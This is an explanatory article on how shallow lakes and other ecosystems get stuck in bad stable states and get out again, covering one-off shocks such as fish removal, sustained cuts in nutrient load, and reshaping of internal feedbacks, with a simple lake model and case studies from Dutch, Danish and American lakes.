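# Getting a system out of a bad stable state: one-off shocks, sustained removal of the driver, and changing the stability landscape

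## What keeps a system in a bad state, and what are the ways out?

Some lakes, fish stocks and grasslands can settle into either of two lasting conditions under the same outside pressure. A rise in the pressure can tip such a system from a good condition into a bad one. Easing the pressure afterwards may not restore the good condition, because processes inside the system now keep it in the bad one. Ecologists call these conditions alternative stable states, an idea that dates back to the 1960s. In principle, the three ways out are one large disturbance, a lasting cut in the pressure, or a change to the internal processes. Shallow lakes are among the best-studied cases.

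Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. In the early 1960s its water was clear, and meadows of stoneworts, which are plant-like algae, grew on its bed. Sewage works and farm streams then carried phosphorus into the lake, and by the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water all year round. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake each winter with phosphorus-poor water. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, traces what followed using monitoring records. Phosphorus and algae fell promptly to roughly a quarter of their peak values, yet the water stayed turbid. Stoneworts returned to the shallowest parts around 1990, but the lake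 as a whole cleared only from 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced bream, a bottom-feeding fish, from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts had disappeared when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they returned only when it was below 0.10.

### The feedbacks of clear and turbid lakes

In a clear shallow lake, plants can cover the whole bottom, and they help keep the water clear. They shield the sediment from waves and take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use. They also give zooplankton, the small animals that graze on algae, somewhere to hide from fish during the day. Clear water in turn lets enough light through for the plants to grow.

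Once the plants have gone, each of these effects runs the other way. Waves and fish digging for food stir up the bare sediment, and the fish's digging also moves nutrients from the mud into the water. Fish eat the exposed zooplankton, leaving fewer grazers to hold back the algae. The murky water keeps light from the bottom, and the constant disturbance makes it hard for seedlings to take root. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, gives a simple way to check that such a loop reinforces itself, by multiplying the signs of the effects along it. Plants reduce turbidity (minus) and turbidity reduces plants (minus), and two minuses make a plus, so an increase in either one leads to a further increase in it.

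The sediment also stores phosphorus. During the years of pollution, much of the phosphorus that enters from outside (external loading) binds to the mud, and when the inflow drops, the mud releases some of it. This internal loading can replace much of what the managers have kept out. A case summary by Meyers describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a treatment plant built in 1973 cut external phosphorus by 80 per cent, but oxygen-free conditions persisted in 1981 because the sediment was still supplying phosphorus.

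The most important feedback differs from lake to lake. At Lake Veluwe, internal loading was a minor factor, and Ibelings and colleagues attributed most of the delay to sediment that wind and bream kept in suspension. Zooplankton numbers did not trend upward while the lake was clearing, so grazing may have mattered less than the textbook account suggests.

In *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) review the mathematical result that a system can have two stable states only if it contains a self-reinforcing loop, and they stress that the loop alone is not enough. In deep lakes, for instance, plants grow only along the margins and have too little effect on the open water to create two stable states. Even for shallow lakes, some researchers prefer explanations other than two stable states, such as slow transitions or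 outside disturbances.

### Valleys, ridges and thresholds

A stable state is one that a system returns to after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting conditions from which the system ends up there, and a basin boundary separates two basins. Ecologists often draw a system as a ball on a surface, the stability landscape, where each valley is a basin of attraction and the ridge between two valleys is the boundary. The ball rolls downhill and settles at the bottom of whichever valley it is in.

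The driver is the outside pressure that pushed the system into the bad state, which for a lake is external loading. As the driver rises, the valley of the good state becomes shallower and narrower until it disappears at the collapse threshold. The valley of the bad state disappears only when the driver falls to a lower level, the recovery threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis, and it means that reversing the last increase in the driver is not enough to bring back the good state.

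Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) sort the ways of getting from one valley to the other into two kinds, moving the ball and altering the landscape under it. Two of the three strategies, cutting the driver and changing the internal feedbacks, alter the landscape. A small model shows how these two differ.

### A lake in one equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, introduced the model that most later work on the subject uses (eutrophication is over-enrichment with nutrients). Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, survey that work. With P for the phosphorus in the water and its algae, and τ for time, the usual form is:

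dP/dτ = I − (s + h)P + rP²/(P² + m²)

Here I is external loading, s is the rate at which phosphorus settles to the bottom, and h is the rate at which it leaves in the outflow. The last term is recycling from the sediment, which is small when P is small, rises steeply at intermediate values, and levels off at a maximum, r. The constant m is the value of P at which recycling is half that maximum.

Measuring phosphorus in units of m, and time in units of m/r, reduces the five constants to two:

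dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The state x = P/m is the phosphorus in the water, the driver a = I/r is external loading, and the parameter b = (s + h)m/r is the loss rate relative to the strength of recycling. All three are dimensionless, so a = 0.05 means that the inflow is 5 per cent of the maximum recycling rate.

Researchers interpret the last term differently. Gromov and Upmann take it to be phosphorus released from the sediment. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, uses the same scaled equation but has the term represent all of the lake's feedbacks together. Lake Veluwe fits only Wagener's broader interpretation, with x as turbidity rather than phosphorus, because its phosphorus fell quickly but its turbidity did not. The equation shows roughly how a lake can get stuck, but it isn't suitable for predicting how a particular lake will behave.

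Take b = 0.52, a value that Wagener uses for illustration, and a = 0.05. The lake is in balance where inflow and recycling together equal losses. Setting dx/dt to zero and multiplying out gives a cubic equation:

0.52x³ − 1.05x² + 0.52x − 0.05 = 0

Its solutions are x = 0.13, x = 0.58 and x = 1.31. The sign of the rate of change between them shows which are stable. At x = 0.30 the rate is 0.05 − 0.156 + 0.083, or about −0.02, so phosphorus falls towards 0.13. At x = 1.00 it is 0.05 − 0.52 + 0.50 = +0.03, so phosphorus rises towards 1.31. The clear state is therefore at 0.13, the turbid state at 1.31, and the basin boundary at 0.58.

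In the clear state, about three quarters of the lake's phosphorus supply comes from outside. In the turbid state, recycling provides 0.63 and the inflow only 0.05, or about 7 per cent of the total. Halving the inflow at that point removes very little of the phosphorus that keeps the water turbid.

The thresholds come from a second condition. A valley disappears when its lowest point meets the top of the ridge, and there the right-hand side of the equation is not only zero but also flat in x. That requires

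b = 2x/(1 + x²)²

For b = 0.52, this holds at x = 0.31 and x = 0.96. Putting those values into the balance equation gives a collapse threshold of about a = 0.074 and a recovery threshold of about 0.020. The balance points at several loads are as follows.

| External load a | Clear state | Basin boundary | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | none | none |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
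| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.47 |

Suppose the load on a clear lake gradually rises from 0.05 to 0.08. At first x rises only a little, but once the load passes 0.074, the clear state no longer exists and x rises to 1.47. Managers then bring the load back to 0.05. The lake was clear at this load before, with x at 0.13, but now x settles at 1.31. When they cut the load further, to 0.03, x is still 1.16. The turbid state disappears and the lake clears only when the load falls below 0.020.

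For a model with a single state variable, the stability landscape is an exact curve. Its height at x is

U(x) = bx²/2 − (1 + a)x + arctan x

and its downhill slope at every point equals dx/dt. At a = 0.05 the turbid valley is about twice as deep as the clear one, measured from the ridge between them.

Whether a lake can get stuck depends on b. The expression 2x/(1 + x²)² never exceeds about 0.65, so if b is above that value, no valley can appear or disappear, and x follows the load smoothly up and down. Gromov and Upmann call such a lake reversible. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake is hysteretic, meaning it recovers only after a disproportionate cut in the load. Wagener calls this range reversible too, because a deep enough cut restores the lake. The gap between the two load thresholds narrows quickly as b rises, and at b = 0.60 they are already close, at 0.102 and 0.090.

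The recovery threshold reaches zero at b = 0.5 and is negative for smaller b. Inflow cannot be negative, so in that range cutting the inflow alone cannot restore the lake. At b = 0.49, for example, recycling sustains a turbid state at x = 1.22 even with no inflow.

Far more detailed models also show two thresholds. In *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, Janse, Domis and colleagues simulated nutrient cycles, algae, plants and a simplified food web, and found that a lake often recovers at a lower phosphorus load than the one at which it collapses. However, the exact cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.65 apply only to the small equation, not to lakes in general.

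### Three operations on the model

A shock, which ecologists also call a pulse, is a large, brief change to the state of a system that leaves the driver and the feedbacks as they were. In the model, it changes x but not a or b. Scheffer's examples are fish kills, herbicide treatments and heavy storms. Lake managers deliberately create a shock through biomanipulation, which means changing the food web to clear the water, usually by removing plankton-eating and bottom-feeding fish. This has often worked, but the effect has not always lasted.

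At a = 0.05, the shock has to take x from 1.31 to below 0.58. If it gets x down to 0.55, the lake then clears by itself and ends at 0.13. If it stops at 0.60, the lake relapses, meaning that it returns to the bad state, at 1.31, after an apparent recovery. A rise of 0.45 is enough to tip the clear lake, while the turbid lake needs a fall of 0.73. Beisner and colleagues describe this kind of asymmetry as the nearest thing to hysteresis on a landscape that does not change. At a = 0.08, no shock of any size would keep the lake clear, because the landscape has no clear-water valley.

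Sustained driver reduction lowers a and keeps it low, a lasting change that ecologists call a press. In the example, the load must fall from 0.05 to below 0.020, a cut of more than 60 per cent, or about 73 per cent if measured from the collapse threshold. Below 0.020 the turbid state disappears, so x falls to the only remaining state without a shock. A smaller cut leaves the lake turbid but reduces the shock needed to clear it. At a = 0.03, the boundary rises to 0.75 and the turbid state falls to 1.16, so a shock has to lower x by only 0.41 instead of 0.73.

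The third strategy, reshaping, changes a feedback or condition other than the driver so that the bad state becomes weaker or disappears. In the equation this means raising b. With the load still at 0.05, the turbid state disappears once b passes about 0.553, and at b = 0.56 only a clear state remains, at x = 0.11. Managers could raise b by flushing the lake faster, which increases h, or by binding phosphorus into the sediment so that less of it returns, which lowers r. Lowering r also raises a, because the scaled load is the inflow divided by r, but the net effect still favours clear water, and at these settings cutting r by about 7 per cent removes the turbid state.

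Managers can also change the water level, although it does not appear in the equation. Plants tolerate murkier water where the lake is shallower, and Scheffer notes that a small change in level can switch a lake to its other state if it is already close to the threshold.

In this example, a 6 per cent rise in b has the same effect as a 60 per cent cut in a. This is weak evidence that reshaping costs less, because percentage changes in different quantities are not comparable and the model does not include costs. The percentages also depend on the choice of b = 0.52 and a = 0.05. The case for reshaping is stronger where b is below 0.5, because the turbid state then persists even if the inflow stops completely. A shock could still work in such a lake, but with b = 0.49 and no inflow it would have to bring x below 0.82.

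### State or parameter?

Beisner and colleagues argue that the division between state variables and parameters depends on how one formulates the model. In practice, modellers treat quantities that change quickly in response to the rest of the system as variables, and those that respond very slowly or not at all as parameters. The three operations look cleanly separate here because the equation has one state variable and two parameters.

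Fishing pressure can be either a parameter or a variable, depending on how boats respond to the fish stock. If boats catch fish at a rate that doesn't depend on how many fish there are, fishing pressure is a parameter, and changing it alters the stock's stability landscape. If boats come when fish are plentiful and leave when they are scarce, fishing pressure is a second variable, as in a predator-prey model. The landscape then has two dimensions and stays fixed, and a sudden change in the size of the fleet moves the system to a different point on it.

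Over longer periods, quantities that the lake equation treats as fixed also change. Gromov and Upmann describe an extended version by Carpenter with three variables for phosphorus in the surrounding soils, the lake water and the sediment. In this version, external loading is runoff from the soil, so managers no longer set it directly. The amount of phosphorus in the soil depends on fertiliser use and on how much leaves the land in crops and other farm products. Sediment phosphorus increases as material settles from the water and decreases as some of it returns to the water or is permanently buried. It changes slowly, and holding it constant gives back the single equation.

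Dredging phosphorus-rich mud from a lake lowers r in the single equation, so it counts as reshaping the landscape. In the three-variable version it is a shock, because it changes one state variable and no rate constants. Both descriptions are right, but on different timescales. For a few summers the lake behaves as if its landscape had changed. Over a longer period, material settling from the water can refill the sediment store, and whether it does depends largely on how much phosphorus still flows in from the land.

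Fish removal is ambiguous in the same way. A single catch is a shock to the fish population. But turbidity responds faster than bream can breed and grow, so for some years the catch also weakens a feedback that keeps the water turbid. At Lake Veluwe, the fishery took about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare every year from 1993 to 1998, which is closer to a press than to a pulse. This added to the effects of the lower inflow and winter flushing that had begun in 1979. In the model's terms, managers first lowered a and raised b, then weakened one of the remaining feedbacks. We cannot tell from the monitoring data what any one of these measures would have done alone. Ibelings and colleagues think that a bream stock left at its earlier density would probably have kept the stoneworts out of the deepest parts of the lake.

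## How large must a shock be, and why does its effect often fade?

A shock succeeds if it pushes the system across the basin boundary. In the lake model at a = 0.05, it must lower x, the phosphorus in the water, from 1.31 to below 0.58, a cut of about 56 per cent.

The shock also has to remove phosphorus faster than it returns. Recycling puts phosphorus back while managers take it out, and between the boundary and the turbid state the net return peaks at 0.030 per unit of model time. If managers remove phosphorus steadily at a lower rate, x falls somewhat, stalls, and climbs back to 1.31 when they stop. The peak of 0.030 equals the load of 0.05 minus the recovery threshold of 0.020, because steady removal has the same effect in the equation as an equal cut in the inflow.

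A shock that falls just short of the boundary can appear to have worked for a while, because gains and losses almost balance there and the lake changes slowly. The lake takes about 12 units of model time to return to 1.20 after a shock lowers it to 0.90, but about 34 units after a shock lowers it to 0.60, just short of the boundary. For comparison, phosphorus stays in the water for about two units on average.

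### When only some changes are possible

When a system has a single variable, the right direction for a shock is obvious. A real lake has fish, zooplankton, algae and plants, and managers can change only some of them, often in only one direction. They can remove fish in a season, but they can't grow a mature plant meadow in that time.

Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2011), in *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations*, developed a method for finding a shock under such limits. A suitable shock exists only if the permitted changes can move the system into the basin of the good state. Mapping that basin is impractical in a system with many variables, so the method searches for a shock in small steps. A computer simulates the system from its present state and finds the moment at which it comes closest to the good state. It then calculates which small permitted change to the starting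 point would bring the simulated path closer still, makes that change, and runs the simulation again. The search ends when a simulated path settles in the good state, or after a fixed number of attempts.

Sometimes a shock works by moving the system away from the target. In one example with two variables, the shock could not increase either variable, but reaching the target directly would have required an increase. The method still found a solution because part of the target's basin extended to the other side of the starting point. In a model of two genes that suppress each other, some switches between stable states could not be made directly but could be made by going through a third stable state. In one test, the method succeeded in all 10,000 simulated gene networks, but it was allowed to change every gene. It also needs the system's equations, which nobody has in full for a real lake.

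### Removing fish to clear a lake

Biomanipulation is an indirect shock of this kind. Managers change the number of fish to make the water clearer. Crews use nets, traps, trawls and electric fishing gear to catch plankton-eaters such as roach and bottom-feeders such as bream, and they usually return predators such as pike to the water. In some lakes managers kill all the fish with the poison rotenone, and they sometimes drain ponds.

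Recovery then has to happen in stages. Zooplankton increase, algae decline and the sediment settles, until enough light reaches the bottom for plants and bottom-living algae to grow. These take up phosphorus and help keep the sediment surface oxygenated, so the sediment releases less phosphorus. Meanwhile, the remaining perch have less competition for food, so more of them grow large enough to eat other fish and can limit the next generations of roach. Removing the fish may take only a season or two, but the plants and predators that will have to keep the water clear need years to develop.

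*What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish* (Bernes, Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) combined data from 128 biomanipulations in 123 lakes, most in Europe. On average, removing fish made the water clearer and reduced chlorophyll, the pigment used to measure algae, both during the work and in the three years after it. Stocking a lake with predators, without removing other fish, had no significant effect. More intensive removal reduced chlorophyll further. We would expect this if a lake has to cross a boundary, but it would also happen in a lake without one.

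Several researchers have tried to estimate the minimum catch. Meijer and colleagues (1999) evaluated 18 Dutch cases in *Biomanipulation in shallow lakes in The Netherlands* and found significant effects only where more than 75 per cent of the fish had been removed. In 36 mostly shallow Danish lakes, where catches ranged from 41 to 1,360 kilograms per hectare, catches below 200 kilograms per hectare within three years had little effect. Above that level, chlorophyll, phosphorus, nitrogen and suspended particles fell to 50–70 per cent of their earlier values. These figures are useful guides, but the distance to the boundary differs between lakes, and some have cleared after smaller catches.

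The effects in the Danish lakes remained significant for 6 to 10 years, after which many lakes drifted back towards their old condition. Søndergaard, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found much the same in *Lake restoration*, a review of more than 70 Danish and Dutch restoration projects. Effects were strongest four to six years after fish removal began, and most of the lakes with long enough records were turbid again within ten years.

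### Lake Væng

Lake Væng, a 16-hectare lake in Denmark with a mean depth of 1.2 metres, has one of the longest records of any biomanipulated lake. Crews have removed fish from it twice. Søndergaard, Lauridsen and colleagues (2017) analysed 30 years of measurements from the lake in *Repeated Fish Removal to Restore Lakes*.

A nearby village discharged sewage into the lake from 1964 until 1981. Diverting the sewage was expected to cut the phosphorus load from 4 to 1.5 grams per square metre a year. Five years later the lake was still turbid. In summer, a white disc lowered into the water disappeared at a depth of 0.6 to 0.8 metres, and cyanobacteria dominated.

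Between autumn 1986 and summer 1988, crews removed 4 tonnes of fish, or about 250 kilograms per hectare. Roach made up almost all of the roughly 201,000 fish caught, but bream accounted for 62 per cent of the weight. The researchers estimated that this cut the stock of plankton-eating and bottom-feeding fish by 50 to 70 per cent, less than the Dutch cases suggest is necessary. The water still cleared. From 1988 to 1996 the disc remained visible to a depth of 1.3 to 1.6 metres, and Canadian waterweed spread over most of the bed.

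During the clear period, the plants collapsed in 1992–93, returned, and disappeared again from 1997. Over the following decade, visibility fell back to its old range, and by 2006 chlorophyll had reached 85 micrograms per litre, slightly more than before the first catch.

The second removal, from October 2007 to May 2009, took 2.8 tonnes of fish, or about 175 kilograms per hectare. This was 30 per cent less than the first removal and below the 200 kilograms per hectare that seemed necessary in the Danish comparison. The lake cleared again, and plants covered 64 to 75 per cent of it every year from 2010 to 2015, when the record ends. Søndergaard and colleagues suggest that a smaller catch was enough because the lake now held many small perch, which could grow into predators once the roach had gone. They could not establish whether the total stock was already smaller than in 1986.

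The evidence that fish removal cleared Lake Væng is fairly strong, although no untreated lake served as a comparison. The lake had stayed turbid for five years after the sewage diversion, and it cleared within one or two years of each removal. Phosphorus in the water fell by about half both times, even though external loading did not change after 1981, as far as is known. The reduction must therefore have come from inside the lake, most likely because the sediment released less phosphorus in summer.

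### Why clear lakes turn turbid again

*Lake restoration* names three probable causes of relapse: too small a cut in external loading, phosphorus released from the sediment, and a lack of stable plant beds. Søndergaard and colleagues also mention the return of the fish in their study of Lake Væng. Removing more fish at the start would not address all of these causes.

If the load is too high, the clear state may not exist. In the model it disappears above a = 0.074, but the lake still changes slowly near where that state used to be. At a = 0.08, a lake starting from x = 0.20 takes about 32 units of model time to reach 0.50, and only another 16 to reach 1.20. The water can therefore stay fairly clear for most of the relapse, so several good years do not prove that a lake has a stable clear state. Bernes and colleagues point out that a lake with only a turbid state would return to it at a pace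 set by the slowest part of its ecosystem. This is usually the predatory fish, whose numbers change over a decade or more, about as long as the effects of many biomanipulations last.

Lake Væng has a high phosphorus load. About 70 per cent of its water arrives as groundwater, which brings in an estimated 1.3 to 1.8 grams of phosphorus per square metre of lake each year. Søndergaard and colleagues compare this with a suggested maximum of 0.6 to 0.8 grams for lasting success. Remains of algae in the sediment indicate that the lake has been rich in nutrients for centuries. While the water is clear, the lake also stores more of the incoming phosphorus in its mud. If the plants died, this phosphorus could return to the water and help make it turbid again.

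Lake Christina in Minnesota is a more extreme case. Managers killed its fish three times, and each time the water cleared for 5 to 10 years and then turned turbid again. Hobbs, Hobbs and colleagues (2012), in *A 200-year perspective on alternative stable state theory and lake management*, reconstructed the lake's history from algal remains and chemical traces in its sediment and found a single lasting shift, in the early 1950s. Nutrients from farmland, waterfowl or both had begun to enrich the lake, and a dam built in 1936 had roughly doubled its depth. A wetter climate raised the water further. The deeper lake supported more plankton-eating and bottom-feeding fish. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the clear periods were temporary products of management. The fish kills changed the lake's state but not its depth or nutrient supply, which had already altered the stability landscape.

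When fish populations recover, they undo the shock itself. In the 36 Danish lakes, bream stayed scarce for years, but roach returned to their former levels. The gains lasted longest for suspended particles and visibility, which depend on how much bream stir up the bottom. They were weakest for chlorophyll, probably because the roach were again eating the zooplankton that graze on algae. In warm regions, fish can return within months. *Restoring turbid eutrophic shallow lakes to a clear water state* describes a four-hectare experiment in subtropical China that combined fish removal with chemical treatment. The water cleared within eight months, but by the warm season zooplankton were scarce relative to algae, most likely because young fish were eating them.

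Plants can also collapse on their own. Canadian waterweed is known for sudden swings in abundance, and when a dense stand dies back, its decay uses up oxygen at the bottom and can release phosphorus from the mud. At Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, a second fish removal had much the same effect as the first. Because the nutrient load was high, plants dominated only in the first few years after each removal.

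The order of events at Lake Væng suggests how these causes combine. The weight of fish in the survey nets rose steeply from 1991, but the water stayed clear until 1996, so a larger fish stock was not enough to cloud it while plants remained. The number of fish kept rising through the 1990s, and the plants disappeared from 1997, as the water was turning turbid. The external load had not changed, so it cannot explain the timing, although it probably made the clear state easier to lose. The monitoring data do not show whether the fish, the plants or the stored phosphorus triggered the change.

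Relapse is common but not inevitable. *Long-Term Stability of Macrophyte Dominance Triggered by Common Carp Removal* follows Lake Wingra, a shallow, nutrient-rich lake in Wisconsin, for 12 years before a single removal of carp in the winter of 2008 and 17 years after. Summer visibility rose by 64 per cent on average, and the lake was still clear in 2024. Nutrient concentrations fell by 24 to 34 per cent and began to follow rainfall more closely, which suggests that the sediment had become a less important source. The water probably stayed clear because fish of the sunfish family preyed on carp and kept their numbers low, plants maintained a dense and steady cover, and thread-like algae took up more of the nutrients. However, much of the vegetation is an invasive milfoil, and heavier or less regular rainfall could bring nutrient pulses that disrupt the clear state.

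Lake Wingra suggests that one shock can be enough if something other than managers then keeps fish numbers down, but it is only one lake, and such long records are rare. A larger comparison is under way in Minnesota. *Evaluating lake responses to carp management*, from the Minnesota Aquatic Invasive Species Research Center, reported early results in May 2026. The benefit of carp removal appeared to depend more on features of the lake, such as its initial clarity and nutrient levels, than on how far the carp stock fell. This seems to conflict with the finding by Bernes and colleagues that more thorough removal works better. Both could be true if the size of the catch matters mainly until a lake crosses the boundary, and conditions in the lake determine what happens afterwards. The Minnesota result is preliminary, and the researchers find it hard to estimate how many carp a lake holds before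 and after a removal.

### Repeated shocks

If one shock is too small or its effect does not last, managers can repeat it. The outcome then depends on the size of each shock and the time between shocks. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to analyse this, using a model that alternates between a kick, which changes the state instantly, and a flow, during which the system follows its usual dynamics.

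The first example is a healthy fish stock that repeated harvests might destroy. Left alone, the stock settles at 100 kilotonnes, but it dies out if it falls below 20. Catching 12 kilotonnes every three months leaves it fluctuating between about 73 and 85. Catching 40 kilotonnes every ten months destroys it, even though both schedules take 48 kilotonnes a year. The larger catches push the stock so low that it grows too slowly to recover before the next catch.

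The safe schedule also reduces the extra loss needed to cause a collapse. If regular harvests continue, the stock collapses once it falls below 54 kilotonnes, so a single extra loss of 35 kilotonnes is enough. Without harvesting, the loss would have to exceed 80 kilotonnes. *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models* (2023) describes the same tendency in other models. Repeated kicks can tip a system even when each is smaller than the distance to the boundary, because the system has not fully recovered from one kick when the next arrives.

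Meyer and colleagues study how repeated disturbances push a system out of a good state, but the reasoning also applies to a bad one. At a = 0.05, a single shock would have to remove 0.73 from x to push the lake out of its turbid state. Suppose managers can remove at most 0.4 at a time. The table gives the value of x just after each removal.

| Time between removals | After the 1st | After the 2nd | After the 3rd | After the 4th |
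|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 20 units | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With removals every 10 units, the fourth takes the lake across the boundary at 0.58, and it then clears without further help. With removals every 20 units, the lake regains almost everything between them and never clears, however long the programme runs. The longest interval that works is about 15 units. Two removals are enough if the second comes within about two units of the first.

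Splitting up the shock means removing more in total. Four removals of 0.4 take out 1.6, more than twice what a single sufficient shock would require. Spreading the removal out further makes it even less effective. Removing 0.4 every 14 units of time eventually clears the lake, but removing the same amount continuously would not, because the average rate of 0.029 per unit of time is below the 0.030 needed to outpace regrowth.

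Basak and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of timing in a model of the spruce budworm, a forest insect whose population can settle at either a low or a high density. According to the American Institute of Physics, in *Identifying the tipping points of recovering ecological systems*, they worsened the insect's growing conditions in two brief episodes. Even if the second episode was too weak to tip the population alone, it could do so if it came soon after the first.

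In a lake whose load is too high for a stable clear state, repeated shocks cannot produce a lasting recovery, but regular ones can keep the water clear for as long as they continue. In the model at a = 0.08, cutting x from 0.50 to 0.20 every 32 units of time keeps x at or below 0.50. If the cuts stop, x rises to 1.47. Søndergaard and colleagues recommend something similar for Lake Væng, where they think clear water will require regular fish removal as long as nutrient levels stay as they are.

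In the model, it also helps to act before the relapse is complete. At a = 0.08, bringing the lake down to x = 0.20 requires removing 0.30 if x is at 0.50, but 1.27 if the lake has already settled in the turbid state. The record from Lake Væng cannot be used to test this, because crews began both removals when the lake was already turbid.

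## How far must the driver be cut, and how long does recovery take?

A one-off shock, such as removing fish, doesn't change a lake's nutrient load, which is one reason crews have had to remove fish from Lake Væng twice. Sustained driver reduction lowers the load. If the lake has two stable states, the load must fall below the level at which the lake was last clear for the water to clear again this way.

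In the lake model with b = 0.52, the load a has to fall below 0.020, about 73 per cent less than the 0.074 at which the lake collapsed. To clear, the lake must keep losing phosphorus as x falls from 1.31. Without any inflow, losses through settling and outflow would exceed the return from recycling over that whole range, but only narrowly at x = 0.96, where losses are 0.499 and recycling is 0.480. This gap of 0.0196 is the recovery threshold, because with a larger inflow x stops falling before it reaches 0.96.

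Cutting the load lowers x only slightly until the load falls below the threshold. Halving the load from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers x from 1.31 to 1.11, while a further cut to 0.019 eventually lowers x to 0.04.

The figure of 73 per cent depends on b, and more detailed models give smaller figures. PCLake is a simulation of shallow lakes that includes nutrients, algae, plants and fish. *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures* (Hilt, Alirangues Nuñez and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to include the algae that grow on plant leaves and shade them. The standard lake in this version is turbid above a load of 1.3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day and clear below 1.06, a difference of 18 per cent. Without the leaf algae, the same model put the two thresholds at roughly 2 and 1. A manager can therefore rely on the finding that recovery may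 need a lower load than collapse did, but not on any general percentage.

### Just past the threshold

A load slightly below the recovery threshold is enough to clear the lake, but the lake takes a long time to respond. The turbid state has gone, yet near x = 0.96 gains and losses still almost cancel. Write u for the distance of x from 0.96, and μ for the distance of the load below the threshold, so that μ = 0.0196 − a. Close to this point the lake equation is approximately

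du/dt = −μ − 0.249u²

The first term is the small surplus of losses over gains at the narrowest point, and the second is the extra surplus on either side of it. Integrating over the whole passage gives the time it takes:

T = π/√(0.249μ) ≈ 6.3/√μ

Recovery time is therefore proportional to one over the square root of the distance beyond the threshold, so going four times as far past it halves the recovery time. The table compares the formula with a direct integration of the full equation. The integration starts from the turbid state at a = 0.05 and ends when x reaches 0.13, its old value in the clear state.

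| Load after the cut | Time by the formula | Time by integration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 257 | 247 |
| 0.015 | 93 | 82 |
| 0.010 | 64 | 53 |
| 0 | 45 | 34 |

The formula overestimates the time by about ten units (not years) because it assumes that the lake starts and finishes infinitely far from the slow region. Even after the inflow stops completely, recovery takes about 17 times the average time phosphorus stays in the water.

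Progress is also uneven. After a cut to 0.015, x is still at 0.90 after 48 units, then falls almost twice as far in the remaining 34 as it did in the first 48. Someone monitoring this lake would see a modest early improvement followed by a long standstill, and could easily conclude that the cut had failed. A lake whose load is still slightly too high would look much like this one for a long time.

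### Can a temporary cut work?

Once the lake has crossed the basin boundary, the load can rise again without bringing back the turbid water, provided that a clear state exists at the higher load. Suppose managers can lower the load for a while but must then let it return to 0.05, where the boundary is at x = 0.58. If they stop the inflow completely, the lake crosses that boundary in about 27 time units. If they cut it only to 0.015, crossing takes about 73. If they let the load return sooner, x climbs back to 1.31. The deeper cut also requires keeping out less phosphorus in total, 1.3 units rather than 2.5.

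A general rule relates the depth of such a cut to its duration. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived it for the opposite problem, in which a driver briefly exceeds a collapse threshold and then turns back. The system avoids collapse if

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the furthest the driver goes beyond the threshold and t is the time it spends there. The constant d depends on the system. To find it, take the rate at which the system returns to its stable state after a small disturbance, square it, and divide by the driver's distance from the threshold. The value that this ratio approaches at the threshold is d.

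Their example is a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects more than about 53% of sunlight for too long. The modelled monsoon can withstand an excess of 0.5 percentage points for about 30 years, but an excess four times as large, 2 percentage points, for only about 15.

The same mathematics applies to escape from a bad state, with the inequality reversed. In the lake model d is very close to 1, so for the lake to escape, the depth of the cut below the recovery threshold, multiplied by the square of the time spent there, must exceed about 16. A smooth cut that lowers the load to a minimum of 0.015 has to keep it below the threshold for about 59 time units. This is shorter than the 73 units for the abrupt cut because the load is also fairly low on the way down and on the way back up.

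The rule holds when the driver changes slowly compared with the system, follows roughly a parabola around its extreme, and goes only slightly past the threshold. When Ritchie and colleagues added random disturbances to the model, the system could tip even if the driver never quite reached the threshold, and tipping became more likely the longer the driver stayed close. A hard winter or a fish kill may therefore tip a lake out of a turbid state when the cut in the driver is too small to do so alone, but a manager can't plan on such an event.

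### Phosphorus that stays in the mud

Managers of a real lake control only the external load, and internal loading continues after the outside source has closed, whereas in the equation they set the whole load and it changes at once.

As a rough calculation, suppose managers cut the external load from 0.05 to 0.01, well below the recovery threshold of 0.0196, but release from the sediment at first offsets the whole cut, then halves every 50 time units. The total load stays above the threshold for about 103 time units. The turbid state disappears only after that, and the slow passage past x = 0.96 is still to come. The recycling term in the equation doesn't capture this delay because its strength never declines.

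The broadest evidence on this delay comes from *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading*, in which Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues collected data from 35 lakes in Europe and North America, 22 of them shallow, for 5 to 35 years after a cut in phosphorus. Most of the lakes had no other treatment, though some fish were also removed from three. The researchers judged when each lake had adjusted by comparing the phosphorus in its water with the amount a standard formula predicts from the inflow and the time water stays in the lake. Concentrations were typically higher than predicted for the first 5 to 10 years, but most lakes had come close to the prediction after 10 to 15 years.

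The sediment probably caused the delay, because flushing alone would have been much quicker and the length of the delay depended very little on the water's renewal time. In a fully mixed lake, three complete renewals of the water wash out 95 per cent of the excess phosphorus, and more than half of the shallow lakes renew their water within three months.

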